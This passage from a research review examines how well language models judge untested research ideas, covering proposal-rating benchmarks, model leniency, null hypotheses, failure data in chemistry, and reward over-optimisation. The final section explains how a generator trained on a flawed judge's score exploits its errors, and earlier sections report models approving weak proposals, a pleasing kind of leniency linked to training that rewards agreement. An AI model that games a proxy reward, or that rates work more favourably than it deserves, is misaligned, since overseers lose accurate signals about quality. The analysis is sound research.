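One way to avoid the publication filter is to ask researchers to score proposals that nobody has carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

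Before the discussions, researchers comparing two proposals for the same question agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These are the clearest cases, and ordinary pairs may have no agreed answer for a judge to learn.

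The best model Baig and colleagues report, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most of the others were close to chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If both figures come from the same test conditions, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Agents need judges mainly for that kind of choice. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

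These labels avoid several problems with published papers. Researchers scored every proposal, including the ones they thought would fail, and there were no results to reward or penalise and no baselines or benchmarks for an author to choose. But the raters learned what tends to work partly from the published literature, so they may share its bias towards optimism and fashionable ideas. They also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the raters nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might improve agreement among raters, but checking whether they prefer ideas that work would require running the proposals, including those they rejected.

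## Whether current models are too optimistic about ideas, and why

General-purpose language models, at least those of early 2026, approve far too many weak research proposals. Newer models that forecast experimental results as numbers show much less sign of optimism. Failures missing from the training data may explain some of the leniency, but several other causes would produce the same leniency, and existing tests don't distinguish between them.

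### Approving weak proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely about soundness, which they score separately from their overall verdict. The researchers labeled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and 2 or less as weak, and dropped the rest. A language model then reduced each paper to a proposal containing its hypothesis and experimental plan but no results, which produced 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

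With a standard prompt, 12 models passed 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. A stricter prompt, which told them to call a proposal weak unless it was clearly strong, cut this to 19.9%, but the models then passed only 36.2% of the sound proposals.

| Model | Weak passed, standard | Sound passed, standard | Weak passed, strict | Sound passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
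| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The gap between the two pass rates shows how well a model tells sound proposals from weak ones. It averaged 18 points with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models stricter without improving their judgment on average. But the effect varied widely between models. Opus 4.6's gap grew from 25 points to 39, while GPT-5.4, which had the widest gap of any model with the standard prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

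These labels rate the soundness of a design, which doesn't determine whether the experiment will beat its baseline. Because reviewers' scores can also depend on a paper's results, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models passed 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% they passed of those in the same 327 that the reviewers' scores marked unsound.

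The experts were much stricter than the reviewers. The percentages for individual models imply that the experts called 241 of the 327 proposals unsound, including 50 of the 119 that reviewers had rated highly. The models passed about 72% of the proposals, and the experts passed 26%. Part of that difference may come from the format. A plan extracted from a finished paper loses detail, and an expert may treat a missing detail as a flaw where a model assumes the researchers took care of it. Only one expert judged each proposal, so we can't tell how often a second expert would have agreed.

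The models do detect gross errors. When researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. ScholarEval, which retrieves related papers before it scores an idea, still barely separated weak proposals from sound ones. It passed nearly everything at its lower thresholds, and at the strictest threshold reported, it passed 65.7% of weak proposals and 73.3% of sound ones.

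The models in this test date from spring 2026 or earlier, and the newer ones were less lenient than their predecessors. GPT-5.4 passed far fewer weak proposals than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 74.0%, compared with 86.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody seems to have published the same test for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the 74% figure comes from older models.

### Few null hypotheses and few low scores

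Models might also be optimistic in what they propose. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central question of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. They then invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses generated from their own papers. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings, which covered each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

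The researchers counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. For example, a paper might predict that bilingualism makes no difference to executive function once socioeconomic status is accounted for. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis of this kind in 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors proposed one, none of the models did. Among 2026 journal articles without a preprint, which the models had therefore almost certainly never seen, the human rate was about 1.0% and no model exceeded 0.35%.

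This difference is consistent but is weak evidence of optimism. Researchers seldom start a study by predicting no effect, so about 99% of the human papers proposed only positive hypotheses too, and many of those hypotheses will turn out to be wrong. The prompt also asked the models for "publishable" and novel hypotheses, which a model could reasonably take as a hint to avoid predicting no effect.

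The models' ratings are more direct evidence. In a study by Bao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a web-searching version of OpenAI's o4-mini scored the same hypotheses as the scientists, on the same nine-point scales. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any scale. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle, even for hypotheses that the scientists had scored very low. Telling the models to give clearly poor ideas a 1 and clearly excellent ideas a 9 increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

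The models were especially generous about the novelty of machine-written ideas. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 6.2, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses 6.7 and the authors' 4.4. The two sets of hypotheses scored about the same on feasibility and probability. But the scientists knew AI had written the hypotheses they were rating, and some may have marked harshly for that reason, which would make the models look more lenient than they are. All three models date from 2025.

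Training on the scientists' ratings produced a better judge. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The biology version picked the hypothesis that the scientist thought more novel 69% of the time, more probable 67% and more feasible 62%. Leading general-purpose reward models were close to 50%. The three untrained judges often did worse than that when they scored each hypothesis separately and the researchers compared the scores, presumably because so many scores were tied. When asked directly which of two hypotheses was better, they reached 53% to 61%, but their answers changed if the researchers rephrased the question.

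Bao and colleagues point out that their trained model scores higher than the rate at which human reviewers agree with each other, which they estimate at 61.0% from 26,731 conference submissions. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were different people comparing whole papers, whereas the model predicts how one scientist ranked hypotheses about a single question. A high score also means only that the model predicts what scientists expect. In the same survey, scientists' willingness to pursue an idea depended about two and a half times as much on how probable they thought it was as on how novel it was, so a judge trained on that willingness would learn to prefer safe ideas.

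Future models may also have fewer null results to train on. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for statements of no effect, no difference or no relationship. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no such statement. The share without one was falling until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. It rose more in medicine, where more of the research involves AI.

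AI polishing of abstracts probably doesn't explain the decline in null statements. In a test, Claude Opus 5.5 polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, and the rate of null statements stayed the same. AI may instead be steering researchers away from null hypotheses, or towards large datasets in which non-significant results are rarer. Only the timing links the decline to AI, since nobody knows which of the papers had AI help. The data also cover only abstracts, and a null result can appear later in the paper.

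### Forecasting results as numbers

Social scientists have tested whether models can predict an experiment's result from its description, a task closer to a judge's. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans, then compared those answers across the experimental conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies that nobody had published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. However, the predicted effects were systematically larger than the real ones.

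Older work with published experiments shows a similar pattern. *Can AI replace human subjects?* reports a rerun of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which produced significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where the original researchers had found none. Better models still exaggerate effects. An updated version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants of five studies. The median simulated effect was 4.9 to 8.2 times too large, depending on how much information the model had about each person.

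Some of this apparent extreme optimism comes from the way researchers measure effects. They usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of people's answers. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.2 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1, so the effect size is 0.2. If simulated people shift by the same 0.2 points but their answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the effect size is 1.0, which is five times too large even though the model predicted the shift perfectly. The paper with the Opus 5.5 simulations attributes part of the inflation to this smaller spread. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that the same lack of variety makes researchers think they need far fewer participants than they do.

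*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that LLMs overestimate the effects of some interventions and underestimate those of others, with large differences between outcomes and prompting strategies.

Asking a model to forecast an effect directly avoids the problem of simulated people who are too alike. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registrations and analysis plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to forecast each effect. The results came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

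Vivalt also checked the models' calibration. A line fitted through the forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5, where 1 would be ideal. When a model forecast one effect to be 0.10 larger than another, the actual difference tended to be about 0.09. The models also gave ranges that should contain 80% of results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, which is within the margin of error of 80%. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the weakest model, contained only 65.3%.

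These are good forecasts, and they make it hard to argue that current models expect every treatment to have a large effect. But the sample includes only studies that released results. The search began with registered plans, so in principle it could have counted the studies that never reported, but Vivalt looked for papers and left out registrations without one. Even within the papers, only 5,307 of the 14,103 possible questions from the plans could be matched to a reported number. Many of the others were probably too vague to match, but some may be outcomes that the researchers measured but didn't report. As the earlier derivation showed, a model can look well calibrated on results that passed a filter and still overrate the ones that didn't.

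### Choosing experiments with feedback

Research agents usually see the result of one experiment before they choose the next, which is easier than judging ideas without any results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight machine-learning tasks. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a fixed coding agent wrote and ran them and reported the scores. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best attempt on each task as the standard.

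Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), where an efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the computing time. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval included 1. These results are impressive because the better of at least two specialists set the standard on each task. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

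However, a model could do well here and still be a poor judge of untested ideas. If it expects too much from an experiment, the score corrects it, and the mistake wastes only one run. Someone who uses a judge to reject several hundred ideas gets no such correction. Jaffe and Sherburn came close to testing this when they hid the scoring rule and the scores on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Fable 5's weaker result on the unseen safety proposals of Baig and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because that test measures agreement with preferences.

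Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of the experiments, given the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. They measured errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61. Because identical runs vary randomly, the lowest possible error was about 0.21. The models had closed half of the gap between these two figures. This measure doesn't include the direction of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the predictions were too optimistic.

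Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which does look like optimism. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. An agent that accepts lucky scores records false positives in its log, and developers may later train judges on that log.

### Missing failures and the rival explanations

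Reading a filtered literature doesn't fully explain models' optimism, because they propose null hypotheses even less often than researchers do in preprints, where the rate is 0.8%. That rate already reflects researchers' decisions about what was worth writing up. A model that copied this record faithfully would also propose nulls in 0.8% of cases. Missing failures can explain why nulls are rare in the record, but not why models propose even fewer. Bao and colleagues suggest that rare forms of reasoning fade when a model compresses its training data. The models were also asked for publishable hypotheses, which may have contributed.

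Vivalt's forecasts are also weak evidence against a strong inherited bias. Preregistered trials should exaggerate effects less than the general literature does. If models had learned a twofold exaggeration from the literature and applied it to these trials, the slope would be near 0.5, well below the 0.86 to 0.90 that Vivalt found. Publication bias may be milder in economics than in other fields, or the models may have learned to discount published effects. Either way, the result doesn't extend to machine learning, where weak baselines also inflate reported gains.

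Training to please users is the most common rival explanation. After a model's initial training, developers adjust it so that people like its answers, which can teach it to agree and encourage. If this were the main cause, base models, which haven't been adjusted, should be noticeably harsher. Bao and colleagues compared three base models with their adjusted versions. Adjusted Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls, but adjusted OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Ho and colleagues found that the base and adjusted versions of Qwen3.5-35B judged proposals similarly. The adjustment may matter a lot in some models, but it can't be the only cause. All of these models are small by current standards.

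Increasing model size doesn't fix the leniency either. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model passed 69% of weak proposals and 72% of sound ones, while the 35-billion-parameter model passed 81% and 93%. The larger model was more lenient but also better at telling weak proposals from sound ones.

Prompt wording has the largest measured effect. One instruction cut the average pass rate for weak proposals by 54 points without any retraining. The pass rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned about how often ideas fail. It mostly reflects how the model interprets a vague question, since "is this sound?" doesn't specify how strict to be. Vivalt's question had a definite numerical answer, which may partly explain why those forecasts were so much better calibrated.

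Central tendency, which means avoiding the ends of a scale, would also make a judge look lenient toward weak ideas. Unlike optimism, it makes a judge score excellent ideas too low. The judges that Bao and colleagues tested rarely used either end of the scale, so central tendency accounts for part of their leniency, but it doesn't explain why their scores clustered above the middle. Clustered scores make ideas harder to rank mainly because they create ties, and asking the judge to compare ideas directly avoids some of these.

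The gap in the training data that most affects judgments of soundness may be a lack of criticism. The papers a model learns from contain many experimental plans but few explanations of what was wrong with them, because authors seldom point out serious flaws in their own designs. This would fit GPT-5.4's success with blatant mismatches and its trouble with subtler faults, but nobody has tested it. To find out how much missing failures matter, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the failures. Existing models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

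## Experiments that add failed attempts to training data

Chemists have come closest to a controlled test of how missing failures affect a model, because they can train the same kind of predictor with and without failed experiments. Their models predict the results of chemical reactions and syntheses, not the worth of research ideas. The results are mixed. In one study, removing failures from good datasets made predictions much worse. In another, a method that used failures helped when successes were scarce but did worse than ordinary training when successes were plentiful.

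In their papers, chemists report reactions that gave a good yield (the share of the possible product they obtained) and seldom report the ones that gave no product.

### Taking failures out of reaction data

Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, took datasets for four common organic reactions and added experimental error, cut the number of reactions or removed the negative results, then checked how much worse the models became. According to the journal's summary, *How clearer reporting of negative experimental results would improve reaction planning* (2022), the added error mattered least and the loss of negative results was "fundamental". A review by Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues (2023), *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*, more cautiously attributes the decline mainly to a combination of sparse data and missing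 failures. That makes sense, because sparse data leaves large gaps between examples, and data without failures doesn't show where the successes stop.

Missing failures are not the only thing that limits these models. Liu, Moroz and Isayev (2023), in *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields*, trained models on 41,239 published amide couplings, an important reaction in drug research. Their best result explained 39.5% of the variation in yield. Several of the same methods explained more than 90% on 4,608 reactions of another type from an automated screening. Screenings record low yields as well as high ones, which could explain the better results, but they also cover a narrow set of ingredients and measure everything with the same equipment. Liu and colleagues report that adding reactions with zero or low yields to literature data did not significantly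 improve predictions.

Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the recorded yields, which adding failed attempts cannot remove. Voinarovska and colleagues compared repeated records of the same reaction and found that the yields had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

### Adding failures to a language model's training

*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025) used a language model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients. The model had already been trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents. The researchers trained it further on a narrow class of reactions in which a halogen atom, such as bromine, attaches to a ring-shaped molecule. The difficulty is predicting where on the molecule the atom attaches.

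They compared ordinary fine-tuning on successful reactions alone with reinforcement learning that also used 748 failed reactions. For the reinforcement learning, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish successes from failures, and rewarded the language model when the classifier classified its predicted product as a success. This table gives the share of 164 held-out successful reactions for which each model predicted the right product, averaged over five splits of the data.

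| Successful reactions in training | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not change the model's score, and the method with failures raised it by 3.6 points, or about six reactions. With 220 successes, the method with failures scored 5.3 points lower than fine-tuning. The extra 198 successes raised the fine-tuned model's score by 13.6 points, nearly four times the gain from the 748 failures.

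Neither row isolates the effect of the failures, because the training method changes along with the data. Toniato and colleagues generated the failed reactions by moving the halogen atom to a wrong position, and nobody ran them. The test contained only successful reactions, so it measured whether training on failures helps a model predict successes. A judge of research ideas also has to recognise ideas that will fail, and a model could get much better at that without scoring higher on this test.

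A second experiment used real screening results and counted any yield of 1% or less as a failure. Adding reinforcement learning with the failures on top of fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% with a tenth of the successes, and from 87.7% to 89.1% with all of them. Failures may therefore still help a little when successes are plentiful, although some of the gain could come from the additional training. Mara Graziani, one of the researchers, says in IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* that the approach has the advantage when failures are abundant and successes very few.

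Lee cites this work as early evidence that failure data improves language models, and it does support that, but mainly for problems with a couple of dozen successful examples. Idea judges learn from thousands of published successes.

### Popular reactions and successful ones

A model trained on published successes may learn what chemists usually do instead of what works best. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) looked for this in Suzuki couplings, which use palladium to join two molecular fragments. They trained networks on 16,748 published reactions to predict the types of solvent and base that chemists had used with a given pair of starting materials. They compared the networks with a rule that always predicts the most popular choice.

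For bases, the popularity rule was right 76.8% of the time and the best network 80.6%. For solvents, sorted into six groups, the gap was wider, with the network right 51.7% of the time and the rule 29.8%. When each could name three of the six groups, the gap shrank, with the network at 81.2% and the rule at 75.5%. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models do not perform significantly better than the popularity rule, which seems to understate the solvent result.

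Their most worrying result comes from a separate test on 316 pairs of published reactions. The reactions in each pair had the same starting materials but different conditions, and one yield was more than 10% higher than the other. A model had to pick the better conditions, much as an idea judge picks the better of two ideas for one goal. Three models from earlier papers were right on 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3% of the pairs, and the popularity rule was right on 43.7%. Random guessing would get 50%. The model that scored 47.0% had predicted the reported solvent and base 39.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the popularity rule. It had learned a fair amount about which conditions chemists choose, but apparently nothing about which conditions give higher yields.

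Beker and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without failed attempts, so they can't say how much of this comes from missing failures. They suggest that chemists' habits and the solvents available in the laboratory may also contribute. A judge trained on citations could have the same weakness, since it also learns from what researchers choose to use.

### Failures from laboratory notebooks

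Laboratory notebooks record failures that published papers leave out. At Haverford College in Pennsylvania, Paul Raccuglia and others trained a model on notebook records of attempts to grow crystals that combine metals with organic molecules. The records covered nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. When the researchers then tried organic ingredients they had not used before, the reactions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists, according to ChemistryViews.

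This 2016 result compares a model with people, so the 11-point lead doesn't show how well the model would have done without the failures, though it is often cited as proof of their value. A later conference abstract, *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, says the notebook data also demonstrated that leaving out failed experiments makes models overconfident. The basic reason, members of the team write in *Rolling the dice again*, is that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed can't predict which conditions will fail.

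Notebooks are still not a neutral record, because chemists chose what to try. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied those choices at the same college. The organic ingredients in these crystals are amines, and 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the published structures. To test whether the popular amines work better, they ran ten reactions with each of 55 amines under randomly chosen conditions. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the 28 others. The difference could easily be chance, but the results don't support the idea that chemists favour certain amines because they work better.

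Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. Both datasets covered the same 37 amines and included failures, so the comparison concerns which experiments people run, not which they report. They tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that were in neither dataset.

| | Trained on chosen reactions | Trained on random reactions |
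|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Test accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| Share of successful reactions found | 46% | 85% |

Always predicting failure would have scored 63%, so the model trained on people's choices had learned rather little. It also predicted failure too often. On the 23 reactions where the two models disagreed, it predicted failure every time and was wrong 16 times. Chemists had worked almost entirely at one level of acidity, so perhaps its training data included too few successes at other levels.

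The random data had an advantage here because the test reactions were random too. Follow-up experiments tested two amines for which each model had predicted successes that the other missed. For these, the model trained on people's choices predicted 16 of 20 reactions correctly, and the model trained on random reactions predicted about 12 of 20 correctly. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other missed, and at least one of its suggestions worked for each amine.

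Publishing every failure would therefore still leave judges with little training data on ideas that machine-learning researchers would never have tried, and a research agent may propose many of those. A judge's uncertainty estimates may not reveal this gap. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that standard methods for estimating a model's uncertainty can't identify predictions that are unreliable because training examples are missing.

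Large experimental records can also overrepresent failures. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules* draws on 66,000 screening experiments, but chemists mostly submitted reactions whose first attempts had failed, so reactions they could solve with a routine literature search are underrepresented. Logs from research agents could be similarly biased if people mainly give the agents problems they couldn't solve themselves.

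### Invented failures

When a dataset contains only successes, developers can invent failures. They might pair the ingredients of a real reaction with a wrong product, or with conditions nobody has reported, and label the result a failure. This assumes that the invented reaction really would fail, which was a safe assumption for the halogen reactions because the dataset covered its narrow field exhaustively and the right positions were known.

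Invented failures also have to be plausible. Toniato and colleagues write that pairing ingredients with random, unrelated products does little to improve a model. Developers therefore look for "hard" negatives, which are difficult to tell from successes, and *Enhancing chemical synthesis* applies this technique to reaction conditions. But the more closely an invented failure resembles a real success, the more likely it is that it would succeed if tried, and then the model learns to reject something good.

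Research ideas have both problems. It is easy to invent a proposal whose experiment has nothing to do with its hypothesis, but current models already catch mismatches that severe. A subtler flaw may not be a flaw at all, as with the supposedly harmful change that improved the dog-breed classifier, and the only way to find out is to run the program. For chemical reactions, *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests having a model pick out likely failures and then testing them on automated equipment.

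### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Another approach is to treat everything without a recorded success as unknown. A solvent that nobody has reported for some pair of molecules may be unsuitable, or chemists may never have tried it. Methods for positive and unlabelled data estimate the chance of success from the recorded successes and the unknowns.

Let Y be 1 if an attempt with description X would work, and let L be 1 if a success is on record. Recorded successes have to be real ones, so

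P(L = 1 | X) = c(X) × P(Y = 1 | X),

where c(X) is the chance that somebody tried and recorded an attempt that would work. A model can learn the left-hand side from the data. The simplest correction assumes that c is the same for every X and divides by it. As with a constant publication filter, this changes the predicted chances and leaves the ranking alone.

The correction fails when some successes are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose a popular solvent and a less popular one would each work for half of all pairs of molecules, but chemists have recorded 40% of the possible successes with the first and 4% with the second. The recorded success rates are then 20% and 2%. Dividing both by the same c still makes the popular solvent look ten times as good.

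Beker and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on the six solvent groups. The corrected network predicted the reported solvent 42.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a similar network without the correction. This difference is well within the variation between runs. However, the test counted only the reported solvent as right, so predicting a good solvent that nobody had reported would have lowered the corrected network's score.

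The method would be harder to use for research ideas, because it needs a collection of unlabelled examples. These are easy to list for a reaction with seven types of base and six of solvent, which has only 42 combinations, but nobody can list all the research ideas that people might have tried. Developers could use an agent's untested proposals instead, but the model might then separate the two sets very well by telling machine-written text from human writing, without learning which ideas work.

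### What a failed attempt shows

Adding more losing baselines to the training data would probably do little to help an idea judge. A record of new ideas that failed to beat an old method would be more useful, but each of these failures is harder to interpret than a failed chemical reaction.

Even in chemistry, an attempt may fail only because of the conditions used. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* retested 11 pairs of molecules that had only failures on record, including three pairs that had each failed under 24 sets of conditions. A model ranked 1,092 combinations of reagents, chemists tried the top four for each pair, and 10 of the 11 pairs reacted with a yield above 10%. The old records were accurate for the conditions they listed, but a dataset that shortened them to "these two molecules don't react" would have been wrong about nearly every pair.

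For a research idea, the conditions include the code, the tuning, the data and the skill of whoever did the work. As a made-up example, suppose 30 of 100 ideas are good, but researchers get the implementation wrong 40% of the time, and ideas that are bad or badly implemented always fail. Then 82 ideas fail, and 12 of those, about 15%, are good. If three teams try every idea independently, only about 3% of the ideas that fail all three times are good. The teams would not be independent if they used the same faulty code library.

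The errors also occur mainly with difficult ideas. If researchers botch a demanding type of idea 80% of the time, about a quarter of its failures are good ideas, even if these ideas are good as often as others. A judge trained on this record would learn to give lower scores to ideas that are hard to implement. That is useful if the agent is equally likely to botch them, but harmful if the agent is a better programmer than the people or models that produced the record.

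Chemists can settle many doubts about a reaction by repeating it. Voinarovska and colleagues describe a system that ran more than 1,500 reactions in less than a day, using as little as 0.2 milligrams of starting material for each. People take far longer to repeat a research project. AI agents make this much easier, but three attempts by the same agent may all contain the same mistake.

Lee proposes sorting failures before training on them into faulty methods, sound experiments with a null result, and cases that could be either. To test whether this matters, Lee suggests asking language models to predict the outcomes of clinical trials with different records in their context: successes only, failures only, both, or both with the cause of each failure marked. Lee expects successes alone to make predictions worse than no records at all, and the marked failures to help most. In April 2026, Lee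 described the benefit of failure data for AI reviewers as untested. Clinical trials are convenient for this test because registries list many of them before the results are known. However, a trial's protocol specifies the treatment in far more detail than a short description specifies a machine-learning idea, so failures with an unclear cause would probably be much more common among research ideas.

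## What happens when the judge becomes the reward

A biased judge does little harm if somebody tests every idea it ranks, but it does much more if its score alone trains the model that writes the ideas, because training then pushes that model towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers have measured the resulting decline in quality in chatbots and, to some extent, in models that write research plans. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the decline comes from publication bias, so only a derivation supports that link so far.

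### Ranking, choosing and training

In the earlier example, ideas of kind A work 10% of the time and ideas of kind B work 30% of the time, but a judge trained on papers predicts 77% for A and 56% for B. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas of each kind.

If the agent runs all 200 experiments, about 40 work, whatever the judge predicted. The judge only sets the order, so its mistake delays successes. The first 100 experiments produce 10 successes instead of 30. If the agent can run only 20 experiments, it picks 20 ideas of kind A, and about two work. Choosing at random would have given four successes, and a correct judge six. But the agent sees about 18 failures, which are hard to reconcile with a predicted success rate of 77%.

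No experiment contradicts the judge if its score is the only reward for an idea generator, as it was for the generators that Tong and colleagues trained. In the example, training steadily raises the share of kind A:

| Share of kind A in the batch | Judge's average prediction | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 20% |
| 75% | 72% | 15% |
| 100% | 77% | 10% |

By the end of training, the generator writes no kind B ideas, so even a perfect judge would have nothing better to choose from. Someone watching only the judge's score would still think the training had gone well.

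### How over-optimisation works

True success falls from the first step in this example because the judge is wrong about the only difference between the ideas. Most judges are right about some differences, so optimising their score helps at first and does harm later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4. A flawed score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the common outputs correctly but puts the rare bad one on top. If someone draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages are:

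| Outputs drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few extra draws mostly help avoid the mediocre output, but later ones mostly raise the chance of finding the rare output whose score is too high. This is over-optimisation, and a test on typical outputs would barely reveal it because the bad output is rare.

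Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

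They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's outputs haven't changed and grows as they move away from the original ones. With d for its square root, the gold score gained by drawing many answers and keeping the best one follows

gold gain = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β describes how quickly optimisation exploits its errors. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

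Under the simplest assumptions Gao and colleagues make, random error in the judge can't explain the fall in true quality. If the errors are independent of quality, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any predicted improvement is real, so true quality still rises. They attribute most of the decline to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which it scores less reliably. An idea generator could run into the same problem if its ideas become unlike anything in print.

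Publication bias adds an error that this experiment leaves out by design, since the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people really want as their main limitation. More training data made their reward models harder to exploit, but with filtered papers, more data only brings the judge's estimate for kind A closer to 77%.

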